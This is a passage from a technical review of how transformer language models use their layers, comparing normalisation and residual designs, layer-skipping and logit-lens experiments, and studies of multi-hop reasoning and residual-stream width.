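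That decline is consistent with *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), which trained pre-norm models of different depths at the same width. The deeper models had higher final variance, and their average layer was less useful. So the more modest claim in the curse of depth, that extra pre-norm layers bring diminishing returns, has better support than the proposed explanation or fix.

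### Normalising after the addition

If fading influence comes from letting the stream grow, a design that normalises the stream itself should prevent it. The original transformer did this, but it becomes hard to train with many layers. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trace the problem to the gradient, the signal that tells each layer how to change during training. When a sublayer adds two vectors of similar size and normalises the sum, the gradient passing back through the sum shrinks by a factor of about √2. After 64 sublayers it is about four billion times weaker. Their design, KEEL, gives the existing stream a large weight α:

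hₗ₊₁ = Norm( α hₗ + f(Norm(hₗ)) )

They set α to the number of sublayers. The gradient then shrinks by less than 1% over 64 sublayers.

KEEL stops the stream from growing, so the relative size of each sublayer's addition no longer declines with depth, but it doesn't make those additions large. If a sublayer's output is as long as the normalised stream, then in a model with 64 sublayers each addition is 1/64 as long as the vector it is added to. The cosine would be about 0.9999 at every depth, closer to 1 than at layer 31 of the first example. Every sublayer would therefore look redundant by BI at the start of training.

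Chen and Wei trained a pre-norm model and a KEEL model on the same 250 billion tokens, then deleted one layer at a time and measured perplexity on web text. The damage grew with depth in both models, and also in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, two released pre-norm models. KEEL's first few layers were an exception, because they were essential. Since the pattern appeared with and without pre-norm, it isn't good evidence that pre-norm causes redundancy in later layers. Chen and Wei's two models differed in the early part of the stack, where deleting a layer did more harm in KEEL.

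These results conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found later layers dispensable in pre-norm models. Much of the conflict probably arises because the studies used different tests. MMLU scores can stay level while text prediction gets worse, as happened when Men and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-7B. Removing a late layer can also hurt perplexity even if that layer turns the residual stream by only a few degrees, because few layers remain to compensate before the output head. But deleting single layers from Llama-2-7B did the least harm in the middle and later layers, so the pattern may also depend on the model.

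KEEL performs better than pre-norm, especially on mathematics. Chen and Wei compared three models with 3 billion parameters. (They count each sublayer as a layer. The table counts full layers.)

| Model | Layers | Hidden dimension | Average of 14 tests (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm, wide | 64 | 2048 | 52.2 | 35.3 |
| Pre-norm, deep | 256 | 1024 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| KEEL, deep | 256 | 1024 | 55.5 | 43.8 |

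Even with pre-norm, the deep model did slightly better than the wide one on GSM8K's word problems, although their average scores were almost equal. Part of KEEL's lead comes from the fact that it can be trained at higher learning rates. At the lowest learning rate tested, it was only one point ahead of the deep pre-norm model on average. Chen and Wei also warn that the method needs a lot of training data.

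Work on post-norm continues. *KiteNorm* (2026) argues that designs that depend on favourable starting conditions can fail once large learning rates move the model away from those conditions. It penalises the variance of the residual stream throughout training.

### Replacing the running sum

Other designs change the sum itself. Hyper-Connections keep several parallel residual streams and learn how to mix them. Attention residuals give each layer a weighted average of all earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on their content. A recent output can then have a large weight no matter how many layers came before it, instead of being a small addition to a growing sum. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that two frontier models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, use related designs.

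They compared ten designs by training models with about 400 million parameters in different shapes, from few wide layers to many narrow ones. Each design had its own best learning rate. The table gives the loss on held-out text for three of them:

| Design | 16 layers, hidden dimension 1216 | 32 layers, hidden dimension 896 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
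| Hyper-Connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

Moving parameters from width to depth made perplexity about 2% worse with pre-norm and about 3% better with the other two. Those two kept improving up to 70 layers, where the hidden dimension was only 640. The trend was the same when Wang and colleagues held the total size of the layers constant, excluding the embedding and output head.

Models with LayerNorm Scaling or KEEL did not improve steadily with depth in these experiments. The 400-million-parameter models were trained on only about 8 billion tokens, so this finding doesn't contradict the results that Chen and Wei obtained with far more data.

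Wang and colleagues also compared individual layers and found that later layers became increasingly alike in the deeper pre-norm models, but kept performing different transformations in models with Hyper-Connections or attention residuals. This suggests that some of the similarity in pre-norm models comes from what their layers learn, in addition to the effect of adding to a long residual stream. It is not yet clear whether both designs still benefit from extra depth at larger sizes. With 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals did, but Hyper-Connections showed no clear improvement. Even at 400 million parameters, variants of the two designs did not improve steadily with depth, and one did best with 20 layers and the other with 24.

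## What later layers do: evidence from interventions and intermediate predictions

A layer that changes the residual stream little may still matter, so the size of the change is not enough to show what later layers contribute. Researchers can test this more directly by skipping a layer and seeing what else in the network changes, or by reading a prediction from the stream at an intermediate layer. Csordás and colleagues did both on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Unless stated otherwise, their results come from only ten GSM8K word problems. They chose math because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to changes in the layers.

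### A change halfway up the stack

They first measured the length of the vector each layer adds, relative to the length of the residual stream. This ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, most steeply for attention, and rises again in the last few layers. The stream's growth alone cannot explain such a sudden drop. If all layers added equally long vectors at right angles to each other, as in the reference case that Gahtan and colleagues use, the ratio would fall by only about 1% between layers 40 and 41.

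The direction of the additions changes at about the same point. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each addition and the stream it joins. The similarity is negative when the layer partly cancels what is already in the stream and positive when it reinforces it. The values are briefly positive near the bottom, then mostly negative until the middle, where they turn positive. The researchers interpret this as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them. They also note that if a layer erased one feature while writing a new one, the measure would show only the erasure, and that the interpretation is less secure if features are in superposition.

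### Skipping one layer and measuring the others

The main experiment runs the same text through the model twice, the second time without layer s. If uₗ is what a later layer l adds in the intact run, and ūₗ is what it adds when layer s is missing, the effect of s on l is

‖uₗ − ūₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖

Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and texts, because a model might use some late layers only rarely. They also recorded how much the output probabilities changed.

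Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changes what later layers add. Skipping one in the second half changes this much less, but changes the output probabilities for the current token about as much. The second-half layers therefore seem to work largely independently of one another, each adjusting the prediction directly. This would explain why Bercovich and colleagues found that fusing MLPs harmed a model made from Llama-3.1-70B less than removing them did. Taking the maximum effect over all tokens may exaggerate the late layers' importance for the output, since a layer gets a high value even if it changes only one close prediction.

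A second version of the experiment skips a layer only for tokens up to a chosen point and measures the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model has almost no effect on later layers or predictions, apart from a few layers at the very top. Only attention can carry a change from one token to another, and a change made in a late layer has few attention sublayers above it. The result therefore also fits the finding that later attention sublayers are the easiest to remove.

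Late layers can still influence the rest of an answer. In this experiment the text is fixed, so a changed prediction never becomes part of the input. But when a model writes its own answer, the late layers help choose each token, and every later token depends on that choice. This may partly explain why removing layers damages written solutions even when those layers barely affect future tokens through attention.

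The pattern also appeared in the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and instruction tuning did not remove it. It was weaker in the Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers mostly did not use one another's outputs from previous tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens at around layer 40, and its early layers mattered less than its late ones, so not every model underuses its second half.

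### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The output head normally reads the stream only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it earlier:

pₗ = softmax( W · Norm(hₗ) )

Here W is the output head, and pₗ is the prediction the model would make if layer l and all later layers added nothing. Csordás and colleagues compared pₗ with the final prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the overlap between the five most likely tokens. On both measures, pₗ began to approach the final prediction around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, where the layers' influence on future tokens also fell. They conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the current token, much like the last two of the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed.

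The logit lens can mislead, however, because the stream may represent a prediction in a form that the output head cannot yet decode. A late change in pₗ could mean that the model has just computed the answer, or only that it has converted the answer into the form the head uses. The tuned lens reduces this problem by replacing hₗ with Aₗhₗ + bₗ, where the matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ are trained for each layer to bring the early prediction as close as possible to the final one.

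The choice of lens changes what early layers appear to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The top predictions in early layers were mostly rare tokens with the logit lens and mostly common ones with the tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of top predictions after the first layer, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions.

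Gupta and colleagues tested whether this result came from how the lens was trained. They retrained it with the weight of the word "the" reduced a thousandfold, and "the" was still one of the most common early predictions. With little information about the context, the best guess is a frequent word.

They conclude more broadly that models use more depth for harder predictions, which seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 of 32, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at around layer 20. For facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token emerged in Pythia at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12.

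The two studies measure different things, though. Gupta and colleagues record when the right token becomes the top prediction, and "the" can do so early because it is the default guess. If that guess is correct, no later layer has to replace it, even if the model still fully analyzes the sentence. This objection applies less to their results for facts, because "City" is not a common default. But those results show that a token is easier to predict once "New York" is in the context, not that the model needs more layers for a problem with more steps.

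Gupta and colleagues find that on multiple-choice tests, the valid options ("A" to "D" for MMLU) rank highest among the model's intermediate predictions by about the middle layer, and the remaining layers choose among them. To check this without a lens, they copied the residual stream from a sentiment question into the same layer as the model answered an MMLU question. The model still replied with one of the four letters when the copy was made in an early layer, but replied "positive" or "negative" when it was made in a later one.

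This experiment shows when the model's prediction settles on a type of answer, but not when the model identifies the correct one. Gromov and colleagues could remove nearly half the layers of Llama-2 models, mostly later ones, before MMLU accuracy collapsed. The information needed to choose between the options must therefore often be in the residual stream well before the lens shows a settled choice.

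### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, the later steps have to happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score:

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the average effect of skipping layer l on the later layers at future tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted toward layers with larger effects. It did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of reasoning steps (hops) in MQuAKE questions. The test used 20 problems at each MATH difficulty level and 20 MQuAKE questions for each number of hops.

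They also replaced one token's stream at a given layer with an uninformative average and recorded whether the answer changed. This shows how deep into the network the model needs the information stored at that token. In arithmetic problems, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, and those needed for later steps did not stay important into deeper layers than the others. The result was less clear for two-hop questions.

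This test can miss calculation that happens at the last token. In the sums that Mamidanna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, the last token had received the numbers by layer 16. Erasing the number tokens after that layer would change nothing, even though the later layers still have to do the calculation.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth in three ways:

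- Cosine: the layer where additions switch from cancelling the stream to reinforcing it.
- Divergence: the layer where the divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.
- Overlap: the first layer where the top five tokens from the logit lens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

They compared base models with versions trained on the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks, from easiest to hardest, were HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24. Each cell gives the effective depth on these three tasks, in that order:

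| Model | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| 14B, trained on long reasoning | 48 | 26, 30, 30 | 40, 39, 41 | 44, 44, 44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43, 46, 46 | 60, 57, 59 | 61, 59, 60 |
| 32B, trained on long reasoning | 64 | 42, 42, 46 | 58, 55, 57 | 61, 58, 58 |

Training on long reasoning did not increase effective depth. Hu and colleagues infer that models trained this way improve by generating more tokens rather than by doing more in each pass through the layers. This is plausible because each token a model generates gives it another pass through all the layers, with the earlier results available as text.

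They also conclude that effective depth does not depend on difficulty, but their figures are mixed. By the cosine measure, seven of their twelve models had greater effective depth on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, and none had less. By the overlap measure, only one had greater depth and four had less. The tasks differ in subject as well as difficulty, so neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of difficulty alone.

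The conclusion that larger models have more ineffective layers depends even more on the definition. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the cosine measure leaves 17 layers above the transition, while the overlap measure leaves only four. The overlap measure also leaves four in the smallest base model, so it doesn't show the number of ineffective layers growing with model size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The divergence measure gave one 28-layer model an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K.

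Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, ran a more controlled test. They argue that the earlier measures average over too many tokens and define difficulty too loosely. In their task, the model reads a short family story and has to combine between two and ten relationships to give a one-token answer, such as "grandson". They used 100 stories for each number of relationships, and the pretrained models had up to 14 billion parameters.

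In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens showed correct answers for short stories several layers earlier than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they solved few of the problems. In a second test, Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original stream at one token and layer to see where the information was at that layer. With longer stories, the models began passing information between tokens at earlier layers.

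That second result partly reconciles the studies. If a model handles a longer chain by starting sooner, it uses more layers without using later ones, so a score based on the average layer number would not rise. The evidence for starting sooner is limited, because Curth and colleagues used at most 30 examples in each setting and found only part of the pattern in stories with a wider range of relationships.

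Training can make models use depth more adaptively. When Curth and colleagues finetuned all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, answers to harder stories emerged in later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Finetuning only small additions to the attention matrices preserved general language ability and performance on longer stories, but answers then emerged at about the same layer for every story length.

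Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Judging by eye from four examples, they concluded that these models used more layers for later steps of a calculation, especially when the training loss covered only the answers. They suggest that predicting the text of a question, which is often uncertain, takes up capacity that could go to solving it. Finetuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic had only a marginal effect.

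*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) calls a token "deep-thinking" if its prediction settles only in the deepest layers, and uses the share of such tokens to measure the effort behind an answer. A model's use of depth could vary widely from token to token even if its average were the same for easy and hard tasks.

### Mechanisms that need more than one layer

Some mechanisms depend on the order of layers. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the head predicts "Curie". A head in an earlier layer records at the first "Curie" that the previous word was "Marie". The induction head then finds the token with that record and copies that token. If both heads read the same input, the induction head would find no record to match.

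Csordás and colleagues see signs of such mechanisms in their data. In one experiment, they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, leaving everything else unchanged. Most pairs of layers late in the model hardly interacted, but a few pairs, some of them far apart, interacted strongly. They also cite circuits that Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced in 2025, including one for addition.

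They argue that these mechanisms combine simple operations into a larger one. They know of no evidence for more flexible composition, in which a mechanism sometimes produces the answer itself and sometimes passes its result to another mechanism of the same complexity.

Two-hop questions come close to providing that evidence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify John Lennon and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six models on such questions. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the name of the song or without the word "performer", because answering those doesn't require both steps.

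They looked for the two names with Patchscopes, a method that copies a stream vector into a new prompt and lets the model describe what the vector refers to. The table gives the average layer at which they first found each name, for questions the models answered correctly. They looked for Lennon at the word "Imagine" and for Ono at the last token. The last column gives the average layer at which an MLP sublayer's addition, read through the output head, first favoured the token that the model went on to produce:

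| Model | Layers | First answer (Lennon) | Second answer (Ono) | MLP favours the output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

In every model, the second answer appears after the first, as sequential reasoning requires, but still by about the middle of the stack. The "later layers" in which Biran and colleagues locate the second step are therefore later only relative to the first step. In Llama 3 70B, both steps are over before layer 40, and the MLPs typically promote the answer as the next token nearly 40 layers after that. This agrees well with the division that Csordás and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3.1 70B.

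The exact layers are uncertain because Patchscopes runs the copied vector through the model again, and this second run might complete a step that was unfinished when the vector was copied. The second answer would then seem to appear earlier than it does. The method also found the first answer in only 46 to 75% of the correctly answered questions, so the model may answer some questions in other ways.

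*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that in multi-hop questions, the final answer often becomes readable at the same layer as the intermediate answers, or at an earlier one, and that this happens more often as the number of hops grows. This counts against a strict sequence in which each hop must finish before the next begins. It does not rule out sequential reasoning in every case, because a model may have several routes to an answer and a lens may detect some answers more easily than others.

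Biran and colleagues also tested why models fail on two-hop questions even when they answer each step correctly on its own. They copied the residual stream from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, so that the model ran some of its layers again. At least one such insertion produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failed questions. This measure is lenient, because an 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs of layers to try and some successes may be luck. The results still support the explanation that the model sometimes finishes the first step too late, after the layers that store the second fact.

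A small model shows how this can arise in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-hop questions about some of them. It learned to answer new two-hop questions, but only when the second fact had already been the second step of a two-hop question in training. Accuracy stayed near chance when the model had learned that fact only in isolation.

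In this model, the residual stream contained the intermediate name by layer 5. For a single fact, one linear map could predict the final stream almost perfectly from the stream at layer 5, so the later layers did little more than convert an already computed answer into output. For a two-hop question, the same map was much less accurate, because the later layers had to combine the intermediate name with the second relation. Passing the stream through the same layers twice largely solved the problem, since the second step could then also use the layers that had learned the single facts.

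Testing this network only on single facts would therefore make its upper layers appear to do almost nothing, although they are necessary for two-hop questions. Some layers in larger models that look redundant on factual recall could also be necessary for such questions.

Long chains of unwritten reasoning steps may be rare in pretrained models because they are hard to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, but the training data needed grew exponentially. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) also treats depth as the main limit on how many unwritten steps a model can take. A model with 80 layers could thus have enough layers for more steps than it has learned to take from ordinary text.

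### How far the two bodies of evidence conflict

Most of the measurements are compatible. Induction heads and two-hop questions show that some layers build on others, while the skipping experiments show that this dependence is much weaker in the second half of most models. A network can also have a few strongly connected pairs of layers even when the typical pair is nearly independent.

The depth score would probably miss an extra step in the first half of the model. Suppose layers 1 to 40 of an 80-layer model have equal influence and the rest have none. The score is then 20.5. If a harder question doubles the influence of layers 37 to 40, the score rises only to 22.1. With 20 questions per level, ordinary variation could hide a change of that size.

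Csordás and colleagues' interpretation of the constant depth scores conflicts with the evidence from two-hop questions. They infer from the scores that models do not break problems into subproblems and combine the solutions, which is too strong a claim, at least for problems with two steps. Their narrower conclusion, that late layers rarely compute results for other layers to use, is much better supported.

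Late layers may also do essential work without depending on one another. If many neurons in several layers each add evidence for the correct digit of a sum, no layer needs another's output, but removing any of these layers weakens the total evidence. This would be consistent with the low mutual influence that Csordás and colleagues measured and with the damage that pruning later layers does to arithmetic.

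### Do deeper models compute anything new?

Deeper models generally perform better. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that the number of layers predicted performance even after they accounted for the hidden dimension and the MLP inner dimension. They wanted to know whether the extra layers perform new kinds of computation or divide the same computation into smaller steps.

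One study compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 14B model, which has 48. The researchers trained a separate linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, 1,344 maps in total, and measured how well each predicted the large model's residual stream. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

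The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Both models start from tokens and end with a prediction of the next one, so some correspondence between early layers and between late layers is almost unavoidable. The best match for a layer can also be a poor one. Anything new in the larger model would be in the part of its stream that the map fails to predict, and the position of the best match doesn't show how large that part is. Csordás and colleagues note that they tested only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

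### Is the residual stream too narrow?

If late layers hardly use one another's results, everything they need must already be in the residual stream when the second half of the network begins. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the hidden dimension might therefore be an important bottleneck. A model could have enough layers for more steps of reasoning but a hidden dimension too small to hold the intermediate results along with the other information in the stream.

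*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a feature written early has to compete with everything later layers write. This is hard to test in an ordinary transformer, because a larger hidden dimension also makes every attention and MLP matrix larger. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studies image generators, distinguishes the residual stream's bandwidth from the workspace inside each layer. Hyper-Connections can increase the bandwidth without increasing the workspace. So can the method in *Virtual Width Networks* (2025), which gives a model of standard width wider embeddings and a wider stream.

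Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residuals*, come closest to a direct test. They divide the layers into blocks. Ordinary layers inside each block share a stream of length d, while a wider stream of length D connects the blocks. Learned matrices convert between the two at the edges of each block, and a normalisation step keeps the wide stream from growing. They trained 12-layer models with d = 768 on 50 billion tokens:

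| Design | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 3.194 |
| Extra normalisation between blocks only | 3.171 |
| Outer stream of equal width (D = d) | 3.157 |
| Outer stream of double width (D = 2d) | 3.130 |

Doubling the width lowered the loss by 0.027, or perplexity by about 2.7%, which is less than half of the total improvement from all the changes. The extra matrices also add parameters, but Wang and colleagues found that the added parameters alone did not explain the gain from doubling. The gain from widening the stream further was little more than the added parameters would predict.

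Their experiment with depth bears more directly on the bottleneck. They held d at 512 and increased the number of layers from 8 to 128. The ordinary model improved less than expected when the number of layers doubled from 64 to 128. This shortfall was smaller in models with a double-width outer stream, and with eight blocks instead of four, the improvement remained almost steady. A wider stream seems to make extra layers more useful, but normalisation between the blocks also contributed.

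Neither result shows that the wider stream lets late layers build on one another. Testing this would require repeating the skipping experiment on models that differ only in stream width, with the same layers, normalisation and total parameters. If stream width is the bottleneck, skipping a late layer should have a much larger effect on what later layers add in the wide-stream model. In a single pass, that model should also answer questions with more hops. If the loss improves but the late layers stay independent, the extra width must help in some other way.

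Such a test should also vary how much of the stream each layer can read. *GHC* (2026) points out that Hyper-Connections with four parallel streams still combine them into one vector of ordinary length before each sublayer. A model could then store more intermediate results, but no single layer could use them together. *GHC* splits each sublayer into groups that can read different mixtures of the streams.

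Two results suggest that width is not the whole explanation. When Csordás and colleagues no longer trained their small arithmetic models to predict the questions, the models used more of their layers at the same hidden dimension. In pruning experiments by Xu and colleagues, 32 narrow layers worked better than 16 wide ones of similar total size, so the hidden dimension did not limit performance more than depth did, at least for predicting text.
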